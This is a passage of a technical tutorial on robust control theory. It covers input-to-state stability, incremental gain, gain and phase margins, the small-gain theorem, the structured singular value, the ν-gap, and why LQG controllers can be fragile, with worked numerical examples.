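Gain leaves out the starting state. It also requires a single constant relating the size of the output to the size of the input, and many nonlinear systems have no such constant.

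A device that squares its input, y = w², has infinite gain, because the ratio of output to input grows without limit as the input grows. An input of 1 gives an output of 1, and an input of 10 gives 100. The heat from an electric wire likewise depends on the square of the current. But such a device is hardly unstable, since an input that never exceeds some limit M gives an output that never exceeds M². Teel and colleagues therefore allow a gain function in place of a constant. They count a system as stable if the norm of the output is at most some continuous, nondecreasing function of the norm of the input, where the function is zero at zero. Finite gain is the special case in which the function is a straight line.

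Sontag combines a gain function with an allowance for the starting state. A system is input-to-state stable if its state always satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(the largest |w| up to time t).

The decay term β grows with the size of the starting state but shrinks to zero as time passes. The gain term γ is zero for a zero input, and it increases continuously with the size of the input. For the running example, the inequality is

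|x(t)| ≤ 0.9^t |x(0)| + 10 × (the largest |w|).

If the loop x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t) starts at 100 and no disturbance exceeds 1 in size, then after 50 steps the starting value contributes only about 0.5. The loop has a gain of 10, so the disturbances contribute at most 10, and the state is at most about 10.5. If the disturbance is squared before it enters the loop, so that x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t)², the disturbances contribute at most 10 times the square of the largest |w|. The loop then has no finite gain, because the state can grow with the square of the disturbance, but it is still input-to-state stable.

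Sontag allows curved functions because stability should not depend on the choice of variables. In the last example, an engineer could record the heating power w² as the input instead of the current w. The loop would then be linear with a gain of 10, although nothing physical had changed. Dower and Kellett agree that many nonlinear systems settle down without a finite energy gain, but argue that energy gain remains important in physical systems.

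Sontag's more general definition requires suitable functions β and γ to exist but does not specify their values. An engineer who knows that a loop is input-to-state stable knows that small disturbances have small effects in the long run, but not whether a disturbance of 1 moves the state by 10 or by 10,000. To decide whether an aircraft stays within its limits, she still has to find a usable γ.

Input-to-state stability is also a stronger property than settling when undisturbed. *Introduction to input-to-state stability* (Dashkovskiy, 2025) explains that the two are equivalent for linear systems but not in general. In one of Sontag's examples, the state x changes at the rate −arctan(x) + w, where w is the input. Without input, the state always returns to zero. But the size of the restoring term cannot exceed π/2, about 1.57, however far the state is from zero, so a constant input of 2 makes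 the state grow forever at a rate of at least 0.43. Any controller whose motor or heater has a maximum strength may face the same problem.

Another of his examples is a robot arm that can turn and extend. A standard controller, which acts like springs and friction, brings the arm to any fixed target. But certain bounded movements of the target can make the arm swing without limit. An engineer who tested only fixed targets would miss this. The arm satisfies a weaker condition, integral input-to-state stability, which bounds the state in terms of the accumulated input instead of the largest input. That bound is useful for a disturbance that dies out quickly enough, but it may grow without limit for one that persists.

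### Incremental gain

A gain compares the response to an input with the response to no input at all. To know whether a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, one has to compare two inputs, neither of which need be zero:

incremental gain = the supremum of ‖S(w₁) − S(w₂)‖ / ‖w₁ − w₂‖ over all pairs of different inputs,

where S(w) is the system's output for the input w. Romanchuk and James (1996), in *Characterization of the Lp incremental gain for nonlinear systems*, describe it as a Lipschitz constant of the system, the term that mathematicians use for the same ratio for an ordinary function. If the incremental gain is finite, the system is continuous in Zames's sense.

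For a linear system, gain and incremental gain are equal. In the running example, the difference between two runs with different disturbances also obeys x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t), where w(t) is now the difference between the disturbances, so the incremental gain is also 10.

Rounding to the nearest integer has a gain of 2, in both the peak norm and the energy norm, but its incremental gain is infinite. Inputs below 0.5 in size give zero. An input of 0.5 rounds up to 1, twice its size, and the ratio is smaller for larger inputs. For example, 1.5 gives 2, a ratio of 1.33. The incremental gain compares pairs of inputs. The inputs 0.49 and 0.51 differ by 0.02 while their outputs differ by 1, a ratio of 50. For 0.4999 and 0.5001 the ratio is 5,000, and it grows without limit as the two inputs approach 0.5 from opposite sides.

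How much an infinite incremental gain matters depends on the size of the rounding step. Rounding to whole numbers moves a number by at most 0.5, so two outputs differ by at most the difference between the inputs plus 1. A thermometer that rounds to the nearest degree is adequate for most rooms, while one that rounds to the nearest 20 degrees is too coarse to be useful, although both have the same gain and the same infinite incremental gain.

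Incremental gain is most useful when a loop has to follow a reference. Suppose the reference is 20 for 100 steps, which has an energy norm of 200, and a draught with an energy norm of 1 is added. If a nonlinear loop has a gain of 2 from both inputs together, this guarantees only that the output has an energy norm of at most about 400, which hardly limits the draught's effect. If the incremental gain is 2, the outputs with and without the draught differ by at most 2 in energy norm. Scorletti, Fromion and de Hillerin (2015), in *Toward nonlinear tracking and rejection using LPV control*, likewise find the ordinary energy gain too weak for nonlinear tracking and propose the incremental gain to secure the usual specifications. The same comparison of two runs comes up when a learned controller imitates an operator and its run drifts from hers.

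A feedback loop can have a finite gain without being incrementally stable, even if it consists of only a linear system and a single nonlinear function. *Incremental stability of Lur'e systems through piecewise-affine approximations* (2016) cites this result from Fromion and Safonov (2004).

Incremental gains of nonlinear systems are hard to calculate exactly, so engineers often use upper bounds instead. *Graphical Analysis of Nonlinear Multivariable Feedback Systems* (2025) describes a method that represents each part of a system by a region in the plane and combines the regions to bound the gain or incremental gain of the whole. The method also reproduces the small-gain theorem, a classical stability test that multiplies the gains around a loop. An upper bound is safe to rely on, but the true gain may be small even when the bound is large.

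A classifier that returns a label behaves like rounding. Typically the model computes a score for a photograph, say between 0 and 1, and returns "person" if the score is at least 0.5, so scores of 0.499 and 0.501 give different labels. Even with a very good model, if a photograph labeled "person" fades gradually into one labeled "no person", the label has to switch somewhere, and two images on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together. If the labels count as 1 and 0, the incremental gain is therefore infinite for every classifier that uses both of them. (With 256 brightness levels between 0 and 1, two different images differ by at least 1/255 in the peak norm, so for digital photographs the ratio cannot exceed 255.) Incremental gain therefore cannot distinguish a good classifier from a bad one by their labels, but it can be finite and informative for their scores.

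## Stability margins and robustness to a wrong model

The gain of 10 in the running example assumes that the plant has a = 1.1 and b = 1. Real plants differ from their models, and robustness in control theory mostly concerns how large a difference a loop can tolerate. The textbook chapter *Uncertainty and Robustness* calls a controller robust with respect to a property of the closed loop if that property holds for every plant in a given set.

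A robustness claim that leaves out the set or the property is therefore incomplete. With k = 0.2, the running example is robustly stable for all a within 0.05 of 1.1, but not for all a within 0.15, because a = 1.25 gives a closed-loop factor of 1.05.

### Describing what the model may have missed

An engineer can describe a set of plants by giving a range for each uncertain number, as in the example above. Often, however, she suspects that the model has the wrong form, perhaps because it leaves out a delay or a vibration. She can then start from a nominal plant P₀, her best guess, and add an error in one of two standard ways:

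- additive error: P = P₀ + WΔ
- multiplicative error: P = P₀(1 + WΔ)

Here Δ can be any stable system with a gain of at most 1, and the weight W sets the largest possible error at each frequency. In the multiplicative form, W = 0.1 means the plant's response may be off by up to 10%. Models tend to be accurate for slow signals and poor for fast ones, as Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese explain in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, so W usually grows with frequency.

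*Uncertainty and Robustness* considers a plant with an unknown delay of up to 0.1 seconds. For a sine wave that repeats every ten seconds, the delay changes the response by at most 6%. The maximum change rises to 62% at one cycle per second and 200% at five cycles per second, where a 0.1-second delay turns the wave upside down. A weight that covers these errors also covers many implausible plants. At five cycles per second, it includes a plant that responds three times as strongly as the model, although a pure delay never changes the size of a wave.

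Engineers call this kind of overestimate conservatism. A controller that works for the larger set also works for the smaller one, but another controller might have performed better on the plants that can occur. The proof applies only to plants in the set, and whether the real plant is one of them is a separate question, discussed in a later section.

### Four properties of a loop

We can ask about stability and performance for the nominal plant alone or for every plant in the set. Suppose a lies between 1.05 and 1.15 and the gain from the disturbance to the state must stay below 15. If the closed-loop factor is positive, the gain is 1/(1 − factor), so the plant with the largest a is the worst.

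| Property | What must hold | k = 0.2 | k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal stability | Stable for a = 1.1 | Yes (factor 0.9) | Yes (factor 0.8) |
| Nominal performance | Gain below 15 for a = 1.1 | Yes (gain 10) | Yes (gain 5) |
| Robust stability | Stable for every a in the range | Yes (largest factor 0.95) | Yes (largest factor 0.85) |
| Robust performance | Gain below 15 for every a in the range | No (gain up to 20) | Yes (gain up to 6.7) |

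With k = 0.2 the loop passes every test but the last. An engineer who checked performance only on the model and stability on the set would miss the problem. If a is off by 0.05, the effect of disturbances doubles, but the loop stays stable until the error is considerably larger.

### Gain and phase margins

The oldest measures of robustness concern very simple errors. Suppose an amplifier in the running example is stronger or weaker than the engineer thinks, so it multiplies the controller's gain by m. Since the loop is stable when that gain is between 0.1 and 2.1, a controller with k = 0.2 keeps it stable exactly when m is between 0.5 and 10.5. These limits are the loop's lower and upper gain margins. The same limits apply if the plant's input strength b is wrong by a factor of m, since only the product bk matters.

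The phase margin measures how much delay can be added to a loop before it becomes unstable. A loop is on the verge of instability when the loop gain PC equals −1 at some frequency, because the sensitivity function 1/(1 + PC) is then infinite. A sine wave of that frequency returns from each trip round the loop with the same size and timing, so it never dies out. To find the phase margin, the engineer finds the frequency at which PC has size 1 and calculates how much later the wave could arrive before PC reached −1. In the running example, this wave repeats every 38 steps and the phase margin is 55 degrees of its 360-degree cycle, or 5.8 steps, so the loop stays stable with a measurement delay of five steps but not six.

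Each margin describes stability over an uncertainty set. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) models the multiplicative error as a real number for the gain margin and as a pure phase shift for the phase margin. Neither set contains plants with both errors at once. In the running example, the loop stays stable if the gain alone rises by a factor of less than 10.5, or if the delay alone is less than 5.8 steps, but with the gain doubled it tolerates a delay of only three steps.

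The margins can also rank two controllers misleadingly. NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value* (2025) compares two controllers for a plant that vibrates at 13 radians per second with little damping. One controller responds weakly to all fast signals. The other has a notch, a filter that removes signals near the vibration's frequency, which lets it respond about twice as fast. The notch controller has the larger phase margin, 65 degrees against 55, and its gain can more than double before the loop becomes unstable. But a drop of less than 4% in the vibration's frequency, combined with a slight change in damping, makes the loop with the notch controller unstable. The slower controller tolerates errors of 63% in both frequency and damping. The notch must match the vibration's frequency, and neither the gain margin nor the phase margin measures the effect of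 an error in that frequency.

Some design methods guarantee generous margins, while others, including one that is optimal on average, can leave almost none, as the next section shows.

### The small-gain theorem

To cover errors of unknown form, engineers use a result about any two stable systems in a loop. Call them M and Δ. M turns a signal p into q, and p is the sum of an outside disturbance d and the output of Δ:

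q = M p, p = d + Δ q.

According to the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if the gain of M times the gain of Δ is less than 1. For a microphone and a loudspeaker, this means that sound must get weaker on each trip round the loop. Lanzon and Papageorgiou (2009) credit the theorem to Zames, whose work on input-output stability came up in the previous section. The proof follows the signals once round the loop:

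‖p‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + gain(Δ) ‖q‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + gain(Δ) gain(M) ‖p‖.

Moving the last term to the left and dividing gives

‖p‖ ≤ ‖d‖ / (1 − gain(Δ) gain(M)).

A bounded disturbance therefore causes a bounded p, and q is also bounded because it is at most gain(M) times as large as p. A second disturbance at the input of Δ would add a similar term to the bound. As in the previous section, the argument needs finite norms, so we cut the signals off at some finite time.

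The proof does not require either system to be linear or to stay the same over time. In the running example, suppose that the real plant contains something the model left out:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t) + (the output of Δ at time t, with x as its input).

Here M is the nominal loop, which has a gain of 10, so the real loop is stable for every Δ with a gain below 0.1. Δ might be an error of 0.09 in a, a push of 0.09 times the state seven steps ago, or a nonlinear force that varies over time but never exceeds 0.09 times the current state. The proof also gives a performance bound. If Δ has a gain of 0.05, the gain from the disturbance to the state is at most 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20, which is the value in the table for a = 1.15.

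The limit cannot be higher than 0.1, because if the true value of a is 1.2, an error of exactly 0.1, the closed-loop factor is 1 and the loop is no longer stable. For a particular error, though, the theorem can be far too conservative. If a is 0.6, the error has a gain of 0.5, five times the limit, yet the closed-loop factor is 0.4 and the loop is more stable than when a is 1.1. The theorem uses only the sizes of signals, so it does not distinguish helpful errors from harmful ones. NASA's lecture also gives a converse for linear systems, which is that if the gain of M exceeds 1, some stable Δ with a gain below 1 makes the loop unstable. The test is therefore exact for the set of all errors up to a given gain, but conservative for many errors in that set.

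### What multiplicative errors allow

Write T for 1 − S, where S is the sensitivity function. For a multiplicative error, the signal that leaves Δ comes back to it through −WT. By the small-gain theorem and its converse, a loop that is stable for the nominal plant is robustly stable exactly when

|W T| < 1 at every frequency.

In the running example, T is largest for constant signals, where it equals 2, so the loop tolerates any relative error with a gain below 0.5. The upper gain margin of 10.5 means that the loop tolerates relative errors below 9.5, but only if the error is a constant positive number. If the error can be any stable system, it can also be negative, and an error of −0.5, which halves the controller's effect, already destabilises the loop.

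Choosing a different nominal value removes the discrepancy. For an uncertain gain between 0.1 and 10, *Uncertainty and Robustness* uses the midpoint, 5.05, as the nominal value because this gives the smallest relative error. For the range from 0.5 to 10.5, the midpoint is 5.5, which changes k from 0.2 to 1.1 and makes the largest value of T 1.1. The test then allows relative errors up to 1/1.1, or 91%, and 5.5 plus or minus 91% is again the range from 0.5 to 10.5.

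The condition also limits how well a loop can track. At frequencies where the tracking error is small, S is near 0 and T is near 1, so W must be below about 1. If the plant's response at some frequency is uncertain by 100% or more, an engineer cannot guarantee accurate tracking there.

Dahleh and colleagues illustrate this with a motor that turns a flexible beam. Their first controller treats the beam as rigid and moves its tip to a new position in a fraction of a second. Because the rigid model ignores the beam's vibration, its relative error reaches 200% for fast signals and is far larger near the vibration frequency. The controller fails the test between about 0.5 and 11 cycles per second, so some beams within the error bound make the loop unstable. Their second controller passes, but the closed loop has exactly the same response slowed down a thousand times, so the beam takes minutes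 to move. Slowing the original response by a factor of only 50 would also pass the test.

### Performance as a second model error

Engineers can turn robust performance into a question about stability. To test whether the disturbance gain stays below 15, they add an imaginary system, with a gain of at most 1/15, that feeds the state back in as a disturbance. By the small-gain theorem and its converse, the loop is stable for all such systems exactly when its disturbance gain is below 15. Robust performance is then stability against two errors at once, the real one in a and the imaginary one. For k = 0.2, stability requires the two errors to add up to less than 0.1. The error in a can be as large as 0.05 and the imaginary one 0.067, so the loop fails the requirement, in agreement with the table.

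For a plant with one input and one output, *Uncertainty and Robustness* proves a similar rule at each frequency:

|W₁ S| + |W₂ T| < 1,

where W₂ is the weight on the model error and 1/W₁ is the largest tracking error allowed, relative to the reference. The reason is that a multiplicative error can increase S by a factor of up to 1/(1 − |W₂T|). In the heated room with u = 99e, S is 0.01 and T is 0.99 for a constant reference. If the heater's strength is uncertain by 50%, the worst steady-state error is 0.01/(1 − 0.495), or 2%, which is what direct calculation gave for a heater at half strength.

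The rule implies that a loop with one input and one output needs no separate design for robust performance if it meets the conditions for nominal performance and robust stability with a safety factor of two. |W₁S| and |W₂T| then both stay below 1/2, so their sum is below 1.

### Several loops at once

Most machines have several inputs and outputs, so testing each control loop alone can be badly misleading. Recht (2026), in the lecture post *Structured Uncertainties*, gives the example of an espresso machine with one controller for water temperature and another for pressure. Someone can tune the two separately, but each affects the other.

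With two channels, T and the multiplicative error Δ are both 2 by 2 matrices. The diagonal entries of Δ are errors in the strength of each channel, and the off-diagonal entries are leaks from one channel into the other. For constant signals, the loop breaks down when I + ΔT is singular, where I is the identity matrix, because the loop's equations then have no unique solution. The smallest error that causes this depends on which errors the engineer considers possible.

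Recht describes a T whose eigenvalues are both 0.5 and whose largest singular value is about 250. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it preserves. The largest singular value is the matrix's gain, the most by which it can stretch any vector. One matrix with these values is

T = [0.5, 250; 0, 0.5],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The second channel has a large effect on the first, but the first has none on the second. If the same relative error δ affects both channels, the determinant of I + ΔT is (1 + 0.5δ)², which is zero only at δ = −2. The loop therefore tolerates any common error smaller than 2, or 200%. But if Δ can be any matrix, it may contain a leak ε from the first channel into the second and nothing else. The determinant is then 1 + 250ε, which is zero at ε = −0.004. A leak of 0.4% breaks the loop because it completes a path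 from the second channel to the first and back, and the strong coupling amplifies the signal 250 times on the way.

Changing T to [0.5, 10; 10, 0.5], with strong coupling in both directions, gives a different pattern:

| Errors the engineer allows | Tolerated size, one-way coupling | Tolerated size, two-way coupling |
|---|---|---|
| An error in one channel, the other exact | 2 | 2 |
| One common factor for both channels | 2 | 0.095 |
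| A separate factor for each channel | 2 | 0.095 |
| Any matrix | 0.004 | 0.095 |

An engineer who tested one channel at a time would conclude that both loops tolerate errors of up to 200%. With two-way coupling, however, simultaneous errors of 10% in both channels can destabilize the loop. With one-way coupling, the channel strengths can vary widely, but even a tiny leak between the channels can cause instability.

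The same thing happens in loops that change over time. NASA's lecture analyses a plant in which the second input has ten times as much effect on the first output as the first input does. Multiplying either controller signal by any positive number leaves the loop stable, and each channel has a phase margin of 90 degrees. Separate errors in both channels at once also do little harm. But the loop tolerates a general matrix error only up to a gain of 0.196, and the error that destabilises it is again mainly a leak from the first input to the second output. According to the lecture, the engineer must decide whether such a leak is physically possible. She might reasonably rule it out if each input drives a separate motor with separate wiring, but not if the motors pull on the same frame.

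### The structured singular value

Errors that have to fit a pattern, such as a separate factor for each channel, are structured. Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, introduced a number that measures robustness to them. The structured singular value μ of a matrix is

μ = 1 / (the size of the smallest error with the given structure that makes the loop singular),

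or 0 if no such error exists. The size of an error is its largest singular value. *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014), a mathematical paper, credits Safonov with introducing the same number independently.

For the matrix with one-way coupling, μ is 0.5 if the channels have separate factors and 250 if the error can be any matrix. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, prove the general rule. If the only possible error is a single common factor, μ is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and if the error can be any matrix, μ is the largest singular value. Any other structure gives a value between these two, but they can be arbitrarily far apart, so these bounds alone may not narrow μ down much.

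For a system that changes over time, the engineer calculates μ at each frequency. Dahleh and colleagues show that the loop is stable for every structured error with a gain of at most 1 if and only if μ stays below 1 at all frequencies. The same test works for robust performance, because the imaginary system that represents the performance requirement is one more block in the structure.

Computing μ is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. According to *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026), a survey of related matrix problems, the proof shows that a method for computing μ could also be used to solve quadratic programs, a class of optimization problems that includes very hard ones. Calculating μ for a small system is still possible, but the amount of computation may grow very quickly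 with the number of separate errors.

In practice, engineers compute an upper and a lower bound on μ. For the upper bound, they change the units of the signals. If the two channels have separate factors, changing the units of one channel changes the largest singular value but not how large an error the loop tolerates. In the example with one-way coupling, a change of units can bring the 250 as close to zero as one likes, and the largest singular value then approaches 0.5. Since μ can never exceed the largest singular value, engineers look for the units that make that value smallest, which a computer can do efficiently. For the lower bound, they search for an actual error that destabilizes the loop. *Structured Input-Output Modeling and Robust Stability Analysis of Compressible Flows* (2024) explains that an upper bound can prove stability and a lower bound can prove instability.

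When the bounds nearly agree, the difficulty of computing μ exactly hardly matters. For the notch controller above, the tolerated error is between 18.6% and 18.7% of the range that NASA had assumed, which was 20% in each direction. The upper bound is exact if the structure consists of at most three separate errors, each of which can be any complex matrix of its size. *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* (2020) proves that the limit is five for real matrices. But *Bounded Real Lemma* notes that in general the gap between μ and its upper bound can be arbitrarily large, and a loop may then look much more fragile than it is.

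The upper bound is exact for a larger set of errors. In the lecture slides *Summary and conclusions*, Lall (2001) notes that it gives a necessary and sufficient test if each error can be an arbitrary system, including one that changes over time in any way. An engineer who accepts this larger set gets an exact answer that is easy to compute, but if she knows that her plant's errors are constant, that answer may be conservative.

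*dkpy* (2025), a paper on a Python package for such calculations, describes how software usually checks the bound only at selected frequencies. A lightly damped vibration can produce a narrow peak between two of these frequencies, which the check would miss. In that case the result does not prove that the bound holds, even though the theorem covers every frequency.

### How close are two plants?

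Additive and multiplicative errors measure how the responses of two plants differ without feedback, which can be a poor guide to how the plants behave with it. The JuliaControl software tutorial *When are two systems similar?* illustrates this with three plants from Åström and Murray's textbook. Plant A is a simple lag with a gain of 100. Plant B has two additional, much faster lags. Plant C is unstable, so a constant input makes its output grow without limit.

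A and B respond so similarly to a step input that they would be hard to tell apart from noisy measurements. Yet when each plant's input is the tracking error, the loop around A is stable and the loop around B is not. A and C respond completely differently on their own, but the same feedback makes both stable, with nearly identical responses. The H-infinity norm of the difference is 4.8 for A and B and infinite for A and C, so by this measure A and B are closer, even though A and C behave more alike under feedback.

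The gap metric and its refinement, the ν-gap, measure distance in a way that takes feedback into account. Both range from 0 to 1. At each frequency, the ν-gap compares the plants' responses P₁ and P₂ by

|P₁ − P₂| / (√(1 + |P₁|²) √(1 + |P₂|²)),

and it is the largest such value over all frequencies, provided that the plants also meet a condition on how their responses wind around in the complex plane. If they do not, the ν-gap is 1. The formula gives little weight to differences between very large responses, because feedback largely removes their effect. For a constant signal, A has a response of 100 and C has one of −100. Their difference is 200, but the formula gives 200/10,001, or 0.02. In closed loop, the two outputs settle at 0.99 and 1.01 times the reference.

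The ν-gap is 0.02 between A and C and 0.89 between A and B. Åström and Murray printed 0.98 for A and B, but *Examples of Distance and Stability*, a chapter of a later textbook, also finds 0.89 and cannot explain the discrepancy. Plants A and B are far apart by either figure.

The distance is useful because it is in the same units as a stability margin b, which also lies between 0 and 1 and depends on both the plant and the controller. If a controller stabilises one plant with margin b, it also stabilises every plant at a ν-gap of less than b. MathWorks, in the documentation for its control software, gives a formula for what is left of the margin:

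arcsin(new margin) ≥ arcsin(old margin) − arcsin(distance between the plants).

If the margin is 0.3 and the distance is 0.1, a margin of at least 0.2 remains. *Distance measures, RS conditions and RP guarantees* (Papageorgiou and Lanzon, 2006) extends the idea to other kinds of model error and shows that a smaller distance also guarantees a smaller difference in closed-loop performance.

One controller can stabilise both plants despite the large ν-gap between them. JuliaControl's tutorial notes that reducing the feedback gain from 1 to 0.2 stabilises plant B with a phase margin of 47 degrees, and the weaker feedback still stabilises A. The large ν-gap only means that a controller designed for A is not guaranteed to stabilise B unless its margin on A is above 0.89.

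## Why a controller that is optimal on average can be fragile

A controller can have the lowest possible average cost and still lose stability when the plant differs from its model by 1%. Control engineers learned this in the 1970s, soon after proofs that a closely related kind of optimal controller has large stability margins. Both designs minimise the same cost, but the robust one measures the plant's whole state, while the fragile one estimates it.

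### LQR and LQG

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises the long-run average of a quadratic cost for a linear plant whose state it measures exactly. With one state variable, the cost is the average of q x² + u², where the weight q sets how much the state matters relative to the input. If the disturbances are white noise, the best controller is u = −k x, and a computer can find k by solving an algebraic equation. In the running example, x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t) + w(t), the k = 0.2 from earlier is the LQR controller for q = 1/450. A larger q gives a k closer to 1.1.

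Most sensors measure only part of the state, and they add noise. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem is to find the controller with the lowest average cost under these conditions, when all the noise follows a bell curve. In the solution, a Kalman filter runs a copy of the plant and corrects it towards the measurements, like the estimator described earlier. The correction is chosen to minimise the average squared estimation error. The controller applies the LQR gains to the estimate as if it were the true state. If the model is exact, no other controller has a lower average cost.

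In continuous time, LQR has a gain margin from one half to infinity and a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), a paper on a rolling oscillation of aircraft, obtains both from the return-difference inequality, which says that

|1 + PC| ≥ 1 at every frequency,

where PC is the loop gain at the plant's input. PC therefore stays outside a circle of radius 1 around −1. If an amplifier multiplies the controller's gain by m, the loop reaches the verge of instability when PC equals −1/m, but for every m above one half that point lies inside the circle. For the phase margin, a point of size 1 that is at least 1 away from −1 must be at least 60 degrees away from it. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, credit the gain margin to a 1975 master's thesis by P. K. Wong and the phase margin to work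 by Safonov and Athans a year later. Both results hold even if the errors affect several inputs at once.

The guarantee does not carry over to discrete time. In the running example, the upper gain margin is large but finite, at 10.5. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-state example in which a gain increase of 2√σ destabilises the LQR loop, where σ is the weight on the squared input. With σ = 0.0001, this is a 2% increase.

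LQG had disappointed its users before anyone proved that it was fragile. Safonov and Fan recount a classified study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft recommended "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify designs based on pure theory. Safonov and Fan attribute these problems to inadequate attention to stability margins, and add that Rosenbrock and McMorran had warned in 1971 that LQG theory left out this essential requirement.

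### A counterexample with two states

In 1978 John Doyle, who later helped to introduce the structured singular value, showed that LQG has no guaranteed margins at all. His plant has two state variables:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w

measurement = x₁ + v

The disturbance w is white noise of intensity σ, and the sensor noise v is white noise of intensity 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². For this plant the optimal controller has a simple form. The input is −f times the sum of the two estimates, and the filter corrects each estimate at a rate of d times the difference between the measurement and the estimate of x₁, where

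f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Suppose that an amplifier multiplies the input by m, while the filter still assumes m = 1. The plant and the filter together have four state variables, and their loop can be stable only if all the coefficients of a certain fourth-degree polynomial are positive. Two of the coefficients depend on m, which gives two necessary conditions:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

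1 + (1 − m)df > 0

With q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10. The first condition becomes m > 0.92 and the second becomes m < 1.01. The full stability test raises the lower limit to 0.93, so the controller with the lowest average cost tolerates a 7% drop in gain but only a 1% rise. If the controller could measure both states, the same f would keep the loop stable for every m above 0.2.

Other weights do not help much. The second condition requires m to stay below 1 + 1/(df). Since f and d are always greater than 4, the loop can never tolerate a gain increase of more than 1/16, or 6.25%. As q or σ grows, the tolerated increase shrinks towards zero.

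The controller is fragile at low frequencies. For constant signals, the loop gain PC is −df/(1 + df), or −100/101, which is very close to the critical value of −1. The sensitivity function 1/(1 + PC) is therefore 101, and a gain only 0.5% too high doubles it to 202.

### Why the cost gives no warning

The optimal controller can leave the loop close to instability because the cost is an average over noise, the calculation treats the model as exact, and nothing in the cost penalises a controller for failing on a slightly different plant. These three conditions do not make fragility inevitable, since LQR also meets them and has large margins.

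In the running example, the average cost gives little warning that the loop is close to instability, even though such a loop usually responds strongly to noise and the average squared state grows without limit as k falls towards 0.1. Doyle's cost penalises the state only through the sum x₁ + x₂. Without noise, this sum is zero whenever x₁ is at rest, however far x₁ is from zero, so a large and lasting offset adds to the cost only through the input that holds it there. The disturbance does not expose the problem either, because it enters both states equally, and in this plant a constant disturbance of that kind has no lasting effect on x₁.

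Training on noisier data would not fix this fragility, at least in the example studied in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018). The example is a discrete-time version of Doyle's plant with larger weights, and its optimal loop was stable only for gains between 0.980 and 1.0007. Venkataraman and Seiler then used reinforcement learning to search for a policy with a high average reward, without giving the policy the plant's equations. The best policy from 30,000 random starts was 8.3% worse than the optimum on the average objective and nearly as fragile, with a gain range of 0.963 to 1.011. More simulated runs would not have helped, because the search already used the exact expected reward instead of an estimate. More disturbance noise makes the optimal loop's margins smaller, in line with the formula above. Noise does not reproduce the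 effect of a gain error, because it enters the loop from outside, whereas a gain error changes what happens to every signal inside the loop.

The second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, shows that average cost is a poor guide to robustness. In 25 runs, reinforcement learning found policies whose average cost was 4% to 18% above the optimum. Their guaranteed tolerance for gain increases ranged from about 1% to 31%.

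It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues call their variant of Doyle's plant contrived, though they say similar sensitivity occurs in plants that respond much more strongly in some directions than in others. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) gives a practical case from LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory. It compares a hand-tuned controller for aligning the detector with LQG alternatives. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin. Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, calls the LQR margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion", because they disappear once the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

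### Repairing the margins

Loop transfer recovery adds fictitious noise at the plant's input when calculating the Kalman filter, so the filter gives less weight to its model and more to the measurements. As the fictitious noise grows, the LQG loop approaches the LQR loop and recovers its margins. This depends on adding the noise where the input acts. In Doyle's plant, w enters both states, and increasing it shrinks the margins. The table shows the results for q = 1 when the designer calculates the filter as if the noise entered only x₂, where the input acts.

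| Controller | Range of m with a stable loop | Delay tolerated, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | 0.47 to infinity | 0.27 |
| LQG, noise of intensity 1 in both states | 0.92 to 1.06 | 0.13 |
| LQG, noise of intensity 1 at the input | 0.91 to 1.08 | 0.13 |
| LQG, noise of intensity 10⁶ at the input | 0.52 to 6.05 | 0.25 |
| LQG, noise of intensity 10¹² at the input | 0.47 to 168 | 0.27 |
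| PID | 0.33 to infinity | 0.08 |

The last row is a conventional PID controller, which adds a term for the error's rate of change to the proportional and integral terms described earlier. A simple tuning rule gives it a wide gain range, and it also removes steady-state errors. However, its LQG cost is infinite, because it passes fast sensor noise straight to the input and ideal white noise in continuous time has unlimited power at high frequencies. It also tolerates less delay than even the fragile LQG loops. Whether the PID controller is better depends on whether the engineer worries most about gain errors, sensor noise or delay.

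In H-infinity design, the engineer first states how wrong the model may be, then looks for a controller that keeps the loop's worst-case gain low enough to tolerate that error. Such controllers can perform much worse under ordinary noise, so engineers often design for both model error and noise. In the LIGO paper, adding an H-infinity bound to the LQG problem improves the poor margins, and the controller still minimises noise within that bound.

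Venkataraman and Seiler propose a remedy that needs no equations for the plant. During training, they multiply the input by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b. This brings model error into the average, so the second and third premises no longer hold. In tests with b up to 0.4, the margins and the average cost grew with b on both plants. But the policy still minimises an average over gains, so the designer has to check the margins afterwards. The training also covers only errors in the gain, so an engineer worried about delay would have to vary the delay too.

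### The price of robustness

The running example shows how the trade-off starts. The table gives the average cost with q = 1/450 and disturbances of variance 1.

| k | Average cost | Increase over the optimum | The loop is stable for a up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.222 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 0.21 | 0.223 | 0.3% | 1.21 |
| 0.30 | 0.256 | 15% | 1.30 |
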